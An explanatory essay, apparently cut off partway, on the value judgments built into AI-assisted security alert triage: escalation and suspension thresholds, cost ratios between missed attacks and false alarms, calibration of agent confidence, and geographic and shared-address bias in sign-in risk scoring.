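# Value judgments in automated security incident triage and response

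## How automated triage and response works, and where value judgments enter

A security operations centre (SOC) is the in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works mostly from alerts, the records that detection tools produce when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026).

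The first decision on an alert, called triage, is whether to close it as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst or a deeper investigation. A false negative, a real attack treated as harmless, lets the intruder carry on, often with nobody looking at the alert again. A false positive, harmless activity treated as an attack, wastes an analyst's time. It can also lead to containment, which means any action that limits a suspected attack. Suspending an account or cutting a machine off the network, for example, can stop someone who did nothing wrong from working.

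Organisations now hand much of this triage, and some of the containment, to AI agents. Each decision an agent makes rests partly on evidence and partly on a value judgment. A value judgment is a choice about which outcomes matter, to whom and how much, and evidence alone cannot settle it.

### Playbooks, risk scores and agents

SOCs automated their work long before language models. The oldest tool is the playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that an engineer writes in advance. For example, when a certain type of alert arrives, a playbook might look up the address, open a ticket, and block the address if it appears on a list. The main advantage of a playbook is that anyone can read its branches. Google's *Agentic Automation*, a guide to its security platform, calls this approach deterministic automation and acknowledges that it handles missing information and failed steps poorly.

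Machine-learned risk scores came next. A model learns from past behaviour what normal activity looks like, then scores each new event by how far it departs from that baseline. Some of these systems trace chains of cause and effect across many machines. But as Tsegai and colleagues point out, their procedure is fixed too, and they cannot gather more evidence when what they have is thin.

A language-model agent gathers more evidence before reaching a verdict. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out, reasons over the result and chooses the next. A triage agent reads an alert, searches the logs, reads the results, searches again, and finishes with a verdict and an explanation in prose. Products tend to combine types of automation. Google lets customers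 place an agent as one step inside a playbook, so that a fixed rule acts on a verdict the agent reached by choosing its own steps.

### What agents may do unasked

Permissions differ considerably between vendors, and even within a single vendor. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms on its own and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. It needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, neither of which would let it disable an account.

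In November 2026 posts on *defender news*, Microsoft describes another feature with the opposite power, "attack disruption", which is on by default and contains attacks "with over 99% confidence" without waiting for approval. Microsoft counts about 68,000 disrupted attacks a month but does not explain what the percentage measures. If it is the share of disruptions that stop a real attack, up to 680 a month could still affect somebody innocent. A related feature that temporarily shields unpatched machines needs the customer's approval before an attack but not during one. Microsoft has therefore judged, on the customer's behalf, when delay becomes worse than a mistake.

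The clearest example for stolen accounts is *The Clock Is Ticking*, a July 2026 product announcement from Blackpoint Cyber, which sells security to the managed service providers that run IT for smaller firms. When its agent's confidence passes a set level, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset and ends active sessions, in under two minutes on average. Cases below that level go to a human analyst.

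Security staff report more caution than these products suggest. In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2026 vendor survey, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval and 13% allow recommendations only. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Some respondents who require human approval may well be running a product that acts alone by default. The research literature has a similar gap. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

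### One alert, from sign-in to lockout

In a hypothetical case, a saleswoman's account at a London firm signs in from Japan for the first time, at 02:00, and starts downloading client files.

A detection rule fires first. An engineer at the firm or its vendor wrote it to catch sign-ins from countries absent from an account's baseline. Whether this account has appeared in Japan before is a matter of fact, but someone has to choose how far back to look. With a 90-day window, an employee who visits Tokyo twice a year would trigger the rule on every trip. Treating 02:00 as the middle of the night is also a choice, because it takes head office time as the norm when it is late morning in Tokyo.

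The records of the sign-in and the downloads go into a log store, usually a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers records from across the organisation and makes them searchable. Keeping records longer costs more money and means holding more information about what staff do all day, but deleting them sooner can leave later investigations without the evidence they need. Someone has to decide how long to keep them, and often the vendor has already done so. For example, Microsoft's November posts list 90 days of built-in retention as a preview feature.

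The alert may never reach an agent. Suppose the firm's directors complained about being challenged when they travelled, and the firm gave them an exclusion, a rule that exempts them from this detection. If the account belonged to a director, the agent would receive no alert and there would be no verdict to review. Rules that resolve alerts automatically have the same effect. Microsoft's agent skips alerts that are already resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to disable any such rules that cover alerts they want triaged.

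Our saleswoman is not a director, so an agent starts gathering evidence. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one such agent. By default it waits five minutes for late-arriving events, then investigates for about 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. It first makes a quick assessment and stops if it classes the alert as low risk. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, looks up when each was first seen in the organisation, and plans further searches to fill any gaps.

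Some made-up numbers show how this evidence changes the chance that an alert is real. Suppose the firm gets 200 new-country alerts a month, and four are real compromises. Two of the four intruders download files in bulk, and so do ten of the 196 innocent travellers. An alert with both features is therefore real in two cases out of twelve, or 17%. The agent then checks the travel calendar and finds no trip. The calendar shows no trip for both of the real compromises and for three of the ten innocent travellers, who forgot to enter theirs. The chance that the alert is real rises to two in five, or 40%.

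Here the missing record pointed towards an attack, but agents often treat missing records as a sign that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues ran five agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity came back empty, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the alerts that belonged to the real attack. An empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing. Closing an alert for that reason means requiring evidence of an attack to keep it open, and it is quite possible that nobody at the organisation chose that rule.

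The best estimate this firm's data can support is a 40% chance that the account is compromised. Deciding how high that chance must be before the firm locks the employee out is a value judgment. One manager worries about the client files and wants the account suspended now. Another worries about locking out an employee who is about to present to a customer in Tokyo while the London help desk staff are asleep. They can agree on what the logs show and still disagree about what to do.

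The agent's verdict tends to blur the two questions. When Google announced the public preview of its agent, it defined a "True Positive" as an alert whose evidence warrants further review and remediation by a human, and a "False Positive" as one without substantial evidence to support more review. By that definition, our alert could easily be a true positive even though the saleswoman is more likely innocent than not. The label sounds like a finding of fact, but it includes a decision about what deserves an analyst's time.

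The system then acts on the label. In the sample logic that Google offers to customers, a true positive leads to remediation steps such as isolating the machine or blocking the user, with no confidence condition. A false positive is closed only if confidence is high, and otherwise goes to an analyst. Customers can add a confidence condition for remediation, and they should, because the label may only have meant "worth a look". With Blackpoint's agent, a 40% case would presumably go to a human, although the company publishes no figure for its cut-off. Its chief executive said in a press release that the company's own SOC staff set the agent's boundaries (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026), so the saleswoman's employer did not set them.

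Sometimes no verdict arrives. Google lets customers choose whether a playbook stops or skips to the next step when its agent fails. If the firm requires human approval and the analyst on duty doesn't answer at 02:06, a default still determines whether the downloads continue.

The last stage is feedback, in which analysts correct verdicts and the vendor or the agent learns from the corrections. Blackpoint retrains its model on analysts' decisions. Microsoft lets analysts teach its agent in plain language, so far only for email alerts. The corrections are unlikely to be a fair sample of the errors. An employee whose account is wrongly suspended calls the help desk within minutes, but nobody complains when an alert about a real attack is wrongly closed, so an agent that learns mainly from complaints will probably become more inclined to close alerts.

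### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about this problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. We want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth on incomplete evidence inductive risk.

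Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main case was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. They had to classify borderline slides one way or the other, and a habit of classifying them the same way makes one kind of error more common in the final result. A SOC makes similar classifications before anyone computes a probability, such as whether a sign-in through a commercial relay in Osaka counts as "from Japan" or whether 60 files count as a bulk download.

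Practitioners reach much the same idea on their own. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, incident responder Matt Bromiley, commenting on a 2026 survey, advises "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you."

The best-known reply to Rudner came from Richard Jeffrey in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act and who know the stakes. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, and answered that settling on a probability of 40% means accepting the hypothesis that 40% is right. Many philosophers find that answer too hasty. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants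 that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but revives his conclusion for advisers, who must put their results into a form that others can use. The same point applies to an agent that reports "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, because whoever set the threshold between medium and low decided how to classify doubtful cases.

Jeffrey's division of labour is workable for a human analyst, who can write "about 40%, no trip on the calendar" to the duty manager and let the manager decide. It fails for a system that must itself close or suspend, because nobody else receives the probability and makes the decision. This objection does not depend on Rudner's disputed rejoinder. At 02:06 the session either continues or ends, and waiting for more evidence means it continues. The software has a threshold somewhere, the estimated probability above which it acts, even if this is only a phrase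 in a prompt such as "suspend if clearly malicious".

Jeffrey's reply is still useful as advice to designers. An agent can produce the estimate and a separate, readable rule can set the threshold, so that the person responsible for lockouts can change the threshold without affecting the estimate. Once someone has specified how bad each error is, calculating the threshold takes only simple arithmetic.

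### "Risk appetite"

These technical settings involve value judgments, because no amount of log data can determine whether to act at 40% or at 80%. In *When machines judge without knowing*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, Patel and Weinbaum call such decisions organisational and ethical, since a response that is too aggressive disrupts legitimate users and one that is too slow exposes personal data.

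The settings partly express the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take on in pursuit of its aims. A board is entitled to decide how much theft the firm will risk to avoid interrupting work. The more sophisticated version of the objection appeals to this risk appetite, but it concedes that the settings involve value judgments, because a risk appetite is a preference and can't be found in the logs.

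The term "risk appetite" leaves out losses to anyone but the firm. The saleswoman may lose a morning, a sale and her commission. The clients whose files are leaving the firm had no say in how much risk it accepts. The firm counts these losses only to the extent that they lead to lawsuits, resignations or lost business.

A risk appetite set as a total also doesn't specify who bears the risk. Suppose a setting mistakenly suspends 20 accounts a month in a company of 1,000 people, and the board sees only that total. If the suspensions are spread evenly, each person loses access about once every four years. If they all fall on the 50 people who travel, each of those people loses access about every two and a half months.

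In the 02:00 case, the judgments sit in six places:

| Where the judgment sits | Factual question | Value question |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How likely is it that someone else is using this account? | How likely must it be before the employee loses access? |
| Baseline | Has the account signed in from Japan during the recorded period? | How long should the period be, and whose habits count as normal? |
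| Exclusion | Which accounts does the rule skip? | Who deserves an exemption, and who pays if an intruder uses it? |
| Evidence standard | What did the searches return? | How much must the agent check before closing, and does an empty search count? |
| Permitted action | What can the agent do to the account, and how fast can staff reverse it? | Which of those steps may it take without asking? |
| Default on timeout | Did the agent or the analyst answer in time? | If not, does the session continue or end? |

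## Setting the threshold: how bad is each kind of error?

Suppose the London firm's agent can do only two things about the saleswoman's account: suspend it or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that an intruder is using the account, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Leaving the account alone is a mistake only if there is an intruder, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Suspending it is a mistake only if the user is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Suspension is the better choice when

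p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP.

Collecting the p terms on one side gives p × (C_FN + C_FP) ≥ C_FP, so the threshold t is

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If a false negative is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. At our 40% estimate, a manager who would leave the account alone must think that a missed intruder is less than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful lockout.

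Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It can justify acting as if something is true when it probably isn't, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The costs can also be non-monetary, and Elkan gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

The rule assumes that p is an accurate probability, that only two actions are possible, and that somebody knows how bad each kind of error is. All three assumptions are doubtful in a SOC.

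### Recovering a hidden cost ratio

The formula also gives the cost ratio for a known threshold t: C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t. Anyone who can find a system's threshold can therefore work out how it weighs the two errors, even if its designers never thought about it. A system that acts only above 0.9 has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it treats a false positive as nine times worse than a false negative. A threshold of 0.5 treats the errors as equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use 0.5 because they minimize the total number of errors.

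Microsoft's attack disruption acts "with over 99% confidence". If that is a threshold on an accurate probability, Microsoft treats a wrongful containment as 99 times as bad as failing to act on a real attack. That ratio can be reasonable because an analyst can still pick up the cases below the threshold. The comparison is then between a wrongful containment and a delay of perhaps an hour, and most such delays don't end in disaster. Interpreting a ratio recovered this way therefore requires knowing what happens to the cases where the system doesn't act.

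Scoring schemes also weigh one kind of error against the other. In a Microsoft phishing trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, which made "malicious" the better answer at any probability above 0.2. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an incident response agent at Amazon Web Services with a score that weights detecting attacks nine times more heavily than rejecting false alarms. One stated reason is that a false alarm wastes analysts' time but "causes no direct security harm". That is fair if the agent only passes its verdicts to an analyst. But the agent scored 0.942 out of 1 despite raising false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases, and a playbook that suspended accounts on those verdicts could cause 85 wrongful lockouts.

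### Is the confidence figure a probability?

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the alerts it rates at 40% turn out to be real. There is good reason to doubt that language-model agents are calibrated. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, although it was still useful for ranking cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' own confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the results also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. Neither paper tested security alerts, but confidence may be most inflated in long investigations, which are probably also the difficult ones.

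The usual remedy is to recalibrate, which means grouping past alerts with known outcomes by the agent's stated confidence and working out what share of each group was real. But real attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a measurement from one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts contain about one attack, and a small firm could wait years for enough attacks to check whether alerts the agent rates at 2% are real 2% of the time.

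Rarity also makes models trained on balanced data overstate the probability of an attack. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events rates an alert at 90%, but only 1% of alerts in the firm's real queue are attacks. The odds of an attack were 1 to 1 in the training data and are 1 to 99 in the queue, so the model's odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction, which assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same in both places and only their proportions differ. If missing an attack is 10 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 9.1%, so the uncorrected figure is far above it and the corrected one is just below it.

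### Escalation, suspension and a third option

Even with perfect probabilities, escalation and suspension need different thresholds. Escalating a harmless alert takes minutes of an analyst's time. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. These figures come from operational experience because there is no standard way to measure analyst effort. Wrongly suspending a clinician's account may stop them from working while patients wait.

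Some made-up numbers show how far apart the thresholds can be. Suppose we measure harm in hours of work, and a missed intruder does 100 hours more harm than one the organisation stops. Escalating an alert takes half an hour. Wrongly locking out an office worker like our saleswoman does ten hours of harm, and wrongly locking out a clinician does the equivalent of 300. It is then worth escalating an alert if the probability of an intruder is above about 0.5%, suspending the saleswoman's account above 9%, and suspending the clinician's only above 75%. An agent that used 9% for everything would close many alerts worth escalating and lock out clinicians who are about 90% likely to be innocent.

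The loss from a missed intruder has to be measured against the loss from one the organisation stops, because even a justified suspension locks out the account's real owner. This is easy to get wrong, as Elkan shows with a published cost table for bank loans. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, but a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash either way. A SOC would make the same mistake if it counted a clinician's lockout only when the alert was false. If every lockout lost the organisation 300 hours, and a missed intruder lost it only 100 hours in total, suspending the clinician would never be worthwhile, however strong the evidence.

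Many systems can also ask the user for extra authentication, such as a tap on a security key. Suppose that one innocent user in ten fails the check, perhaps because of a flat phone battery, and gets locked out anyway. Suppose also that one intruder in ten passes it. The expected cost of the check is then a tenth of the lockout cost if the user is innocent, and ten hours if the user is an intruder. Comparing this with the expected costs of suspending and of doing nothing gives these thresholds:

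| | Saleswoman | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful lockout | 10 hours | 300 hours |
| Suspend above, if there is no extra check | 9% | 75% |
| Ask for the extra check above | 1.1% | 25% |
| Suspend above, if the extra check is available | 47% | 96% |

At 40%, the agent now asks the saleswoman to confirm who she is instead of locking her out. It asks a clinician at 40% to do the same, though with only two options it would have left the clinician's session running.

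These results depend heavily on how often intruders pass the check. If half of them do, the threshold for suspending the saleswoman falls from 47% to 15%, and the agent should lock her out after all. How often intruders pass is a factual question that the firm can investigate. Some arguments that appear to be about values may really be about how well the extra check works.

### A simulated test of the formula

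In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the two-action formula to simulated triage. Each alert was a record from UNSW-NB15, a 2015 collection of network traffic. They used two ordinary classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, and assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The study compared three interfaces using simulated analysts only, so each interface amounted to a rule for when to escalate. The baseline shows only a label, and the analyst escalates at a probability of 0.5. The "misaligned" interface shows the model's raw confidence, and the analyst escalates at 0.7. The "aligned" interface shows calibrated confidence and recommends escalating at 0.0909. The last column below shows the cost recalculated as if both errors were equally bad.

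| Model | Interface | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 | 36,652 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 | 41,775 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 | 22,682 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 | 39,434 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 | 35,190 |
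| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 | 18,084 |

With the random forest, the aligned rule reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 in exchange for about 6,000 more false alarms. This is a big improvement, but it is little evidence that 10:1 is the right ratio. The aligned rule would still be better if the errors were equally bad, or even if a false alarm were two and a half times worse than a missed attack. The raw probabilities must have been poor. The aligned rule changes both the calibration and the threshold, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

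The framework includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55. At a threshold of 0.0909 this rule has no effect, because the agent already escalates all of those alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge that a simulation can't capture how experience and workload affect real analysts, and that real triage offers more than two choices. They have designed a study with 40 participants but have not yet run it.

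### How false alarms lead to missed attacks

With a fixed ratio, each false positive counts as a small, separate harm. An experiment run in 2019, before SOCs had language-model agents, suggests that these harms can build up. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes the experiment, in which 52 volunteers at an American university, many of them students, played junior analysts. They judged alarms about accounts that had signed in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false, and the other saw seven true and 43 false.

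The researchers expected the second group to miss a larger share of the attacks, but found no significant difference. The median participant caught about 85% of the true alarms in both groups. Precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, fell from a median of 80% to 33%, but most of that drop occurred because a higher proportion of the second group's alarms were false. Someone who escalated 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones in both groups would have a precision of 80% in the first and 39% in the second.

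The more useful finding is that the group with more false alarms took 40% longer to finish, averaging 21.4 seconds per alarm compared with 15.6. At those speeds, an analyst gets through about 168 alarms an hour instead of 231. Everyone in the experiment finished, so the slower pace did no damage, but in a SOC with a full queue, some of the alarms the analyst never reaches may be real attacks. False alarms may also dull attention once attacks are very rare. The paper discusses earlier email research in which detection did get worse, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

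The cost of a false positive, C_FP, depends on how busy the team is. On a quiet night, half an hour spent on a harmless alert costs half an hour's pay. When the queue is full, that half hour can also leave nobody with time to look at a real attack, and C_FP should include that risk.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

Many teams set no threshold and instead work down a ranked list of alerts until the shift ends. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recommend this method because fixed thresholds usually produce too many alerts for the team or too few. In their tests on eight sets of alerts, a weighted mix of simple signals, such as several different rules firing on one machine within an hour, ranked true alerts above false ones far better than severity levels did.

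Even when alerts are ranked well, staffing determines the threshold. Suppose three analysts can review 36 alerts in a shift, and the 36th has a 4% chance of being real. By the inverted formula, the team is behaving as if a missed attack were 24 times worse than a wasted review. If two analysts call in sick, the third can review only 12 alerts. The 12th has a 15% chance of being real, so the ratio falls below 6:1, even though nobody at the firm decided that attacks matter less that day.

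When there are too few analysts, a fixed threshold works worse than one that adjusts to capacity, because it keeps raising alerts that expire before anyone reviews them. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments, where analysts must act before the money has gone. With half the usual number of analysts, 77% of alerts expired unreviewed under a fixed threshold, compared with 12% under a rule that raised fewer alerts when capacity was short. The share of fraud caught before settlement was slightly higher under the fixed threshold with full staffing (0.565, compared with 0.516), but much lower with half the analysts (0.244, compared with 0.402).

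Caps on the number of alerts can have the same effect. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replays detection scores from a recorded attack through a queue limited to ten alerts. Earlier alerts filled the queue, so the cap discarded both alerts from the attack, even though four of the five detection models had flagged them. The paper presents this as a counterexample, not a typical failure rate, and a ten-alert cap worked well in another of its tests.

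Every SOC has limited capacity, but it can set the limit deliberately. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a method for evaluating classifiers, has stakeholders explicitly set a maximum number of alarms alongside the costs of errors. A SOC that did this could tell its board which cost ratio its current staffing implies and what would change if it hired another analyst.

### Where the costs come from

Most published ratios are guesses. Bono's scoring implies 4:1, and Chowdhury and Tanvir assume 10:1. *SecureBank* (2025), a paper on banking security, uses 50:1 and calls this an experimental assumption, not an estimate of real costs. These ratios give thresholds of 20%, 9% and 2%. Before the agent checked the travel calendar, the saleswoman's alert had a 17% chance of being real, so the agent would have acted under the 10:1 and 50:1 ratios but not under 4:1.

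Better data would help, but losses from cyberattacks have such a long tail that even good data leave the ratio uncertain. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) reports a mean loss of $19.05 million for malicious data breaches and a median of $0.50 million. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $1,000 and one missed compromise in a hundred leads to such a breach. At the median loss, a missed compromise costs $5,000 on average, so the ratio is 5:1 and the threshold is 17%. At the mean loss, the ratio is about 190:1 and the threshold is 0.5%.

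The formula uses expected costs, so it requires the mean. But a few enormous losses dominate the mean, and these data may not have a stable one. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of cyber losses, which measures how quickly large losses become rare. If the index is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite. Taken literally, an infinite mean would set the threshold at zero, and the agent would have to suspend everyone.

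In practice somebody has to decide where to cap the loss, which is a value judgment. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so its finance director might reasonably set the cap there. But much of the damage from the largest events falls on others. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied insurance claims from events that hit several organisations at once, such as the attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments processor. They estimate that events ten times larger are only five to seven times rarer. If this holds, each tenfold increase in size adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and a cap at the firm's own assets would leave out the losses that matter most to everyone else.

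Counting outsiders' losses can also raise the threshold. Suppose the firm puts its own loss at 10 for a missed intruder and 1 for a wrongful lockout, which gives a threshold of about 9%. The saleswoman's lost commission adds 4 to the loss from the lockout. If the firm's clients would lose another 10 from the theft, the ratio becomes 20:5 and the threshold rises to 20%. If they would lose another 90, the ratio becomes 100:5 and the threshold falls to about 5%.

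### Should anyone write down a number?

A sceptic could reasonably reject these figures. The threshold of 0.0909 looks like a measurement, but it came from a round guess of ten. Converting delayed treatment into 300 hours of work hides that patients bear the harm, and a hospital may refuse to make that trade. It could rule that no agent may suspend a clinician on duty, whatever the probability. That policy is sensible, and no finite ratio between the harms of the two errors can express it. Uetz and colleagues show similar caution. Their method lets engineers raise the scores of alerts about important people or machines, but they left these adjustments out of their tests because defining them is "largely subjective".

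The case for numbers is stronger than it first appears, mainly because the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. For an alert at 40%, the firm's managers don't need to settle whether the ratio is 4:1 or 50:1. If they have only two options, they just need to agree that it is above 1.5:1. Ratios of 4:1, 10:1 and 50:1 lead to different decisions only for alerts between 2% and 20%, so the managers can concentrate on those. Writing the costs down also exposes mistakes. Elkan could find the contradiction in the loan table only because somebody had published it.

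Leaving out the ratio also makes the threshold hard to find. If the agent's only instruction is "suspend if clearly malicious", people have to test it to learn whether it acts at 60% or 95% confidence. A range, such as "between 5:1 and 20:1 for office staff", shows the uncertainty and still lets a manager see when the agent is outside it. An organisation that is unwilling to trade one harm against another should set a firm limit instead of inventing a ratio.

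## Trust based on where people connect from and who they are

People make value judgments when they decide what counts as evidence, and again when they set the threshold for how strong it must be before an agent acts. A detection that treats connections from an unfamiliar country as suspicious makes some honest employees more likely than others to look like intruders, and it tends to affect the same people every month.

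### How Microsoft scores a sign-in

Many organisations manage their accounts with Microsoft Entra ID, which rates how risky each sign-in looks. Microsoft describes this risk as the probability that the person signing in isn't the account's owner. The rating draws on a list of detections. In its public descriptions from May 2026, Microsoft explains what each detection looks for but gives no formulas or error rates.

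The atypical travel detection compares two sign-ins from distant places, at least one of them unusual for the user, and checks whether the user had time to travel between them. It ignores VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and places where others in the organisation regularly sign in. Its learning period for a new user is 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first.

Ignoring sign-ins from places where colleagues work prevents many false alarms, because someone who signs in from the firm's Tokyo office is probably visiting it. But it also means that whether the saleswoman is flagged depends on where her colleagues work. If the firm had 50 people in Tokyo, her sign-in would probably not trigger this detection. An employee who travels somewhere the firm has no staff gets no such allowance, even on an ordinary trip. An intruder can also take advantage of the rule by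 renting an IP address in a city where the firm has an office.

A related product, Defender for Cloud Apps, makes this allowance depend on a sensitivity setting. According to Microsoft's *Detect Threats*, low sensitivity suppresses alerts about activity that matches either the organisation's habits or the user's own. Medium sensitivity suppresses them only when the activity matches the user's habits, and high sensitivity makes neither allowance. An administrator who moves the setting from low to medium probably just wants to catch more attacks, but the change also removes an advantage that staff at large offices had over everyone else.

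Microsoft's *Conditional Access* explains that administrators can also mark address ranges as trusted. A common policy requires extra authentication only from people outside the corporate network, so office staff skip a check that home workers and travellers face every day. Locked doors and a receptionist help keep strangers out of an office, but an intruder who already controls an office computer also skips the check.

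Some organisations go further and block countries where they never do business, although their employees may have family there. Entra can work out the country from the internet address or from the employee's phone. The phone's location is harder to fake, but the employee has to share it every hour, and Microsoft recommends this method only for very sensitive applications. Some addresses don't map to any country, and the administrator has to decide whether the block applies to them.

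Entra also flags anonymous addresses, such as those of the Tor network. Microsoft says these are typically used by people who want to hide their location or device "for potentially malicious intent". The strength of this evidence depends on the workplace. Suppose 30% of intruders use Tor. A Tor sign-in then multiplies the odds that the user is an intruder by 300 at an accounting firm where one employee in 1,000 uses Tor, but by only three at a newspaper where one reporter in ten uses it to protect sources. A vendor that ships one rule to both customers has to guess which is typical.

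Smaller customers may never learn which detection flagged their employee. Without Microsoft's more expensive P2 licence, they see only "Additional risk detected" for many detections, including atypical travel. A charity on the free licence could suspend someone because of a work trip without knowing the reason or being able to explain it to them.

### When thousands of people share an address

Most of these rules rely on an internet address to identify a person, or at least a place, which it doesn't do in much of the world. Internet providers that are short of addresses use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so the shortage is worst in countries that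 came online later.

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, studied the effects of sharing IP addresses in October 2025. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed first collected addresses whose type they could establish independently. They traced network routes from more than 9,000 measurement devices, searched providers' records for names that reveal sharing, and subscribed to VPN services to see which addresses they used. This gave them over 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and almost 900,000 addresses that each belonged to a single subscriber. They then trained a classifier to tell the types apart, mainly by how varied the traffic from each address and its neighbours was. The classifier was 98% accurate on addresses not used in training.

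Cloudflare's bot detector labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from CGNAT addresses as bots, compared with 4.7% from other addresses. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% compared with 13.1%, because some unshared addresses carry only bot traffic. Yet CGNAT addresses hit rate limits, which cap how many requests a site accepts, three times as often as other addresses.

The bot detector therefore didn't produce the gap. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely cause is the rules that Cloudflare's customers write for their own sites. Their earlier slides, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, report that CGNAT addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, which helps explain how such rules could cause the gap. If a site accepts 100 requests a minute from each address, a visitor who makes ten never reaches the limit, but 20 such visitors sharing one address exceed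 it. Whoever set that limit was treating each address as one person, perhaps without considering that people share addresses.

The share of addresses that use CGNAT is highest in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. African providers also put more customers behind each CGNAT address. Brazil, India and the United States have the most CGNAT addresses in total, so this isn't only a problem for poor countries.

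The study concerns web filtering, where a visitor who hits a rate limit usually just waits or tries again. Nobody has shown that employees on shared addresses lose their accounts three times as often, but something similar could happen. Entra flags an address as malicious partly because many sign-in attempts from it use invalid credentials, so one customer guessing passwords could get the address flagged for everyone who shares it. However, the other customers' successful sign-ins would lower the failure rate, so the effect might be small.

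### Two regions and one signal

Bad assumptions about addresses are fixable, at least in principle. The problem is harder when the data are accurate and attacks really do come more often from one place.

Suppose a firm sees 10,000 legitimate sign-ins from each of two regions, all by different people. Region A also has 10 sign-ins by intruders, and region B has 100. A signal, such as an unfamiliar network, fires on 1% of legitimate sign-ins and 90% of intruders' sign-ins in both regions.

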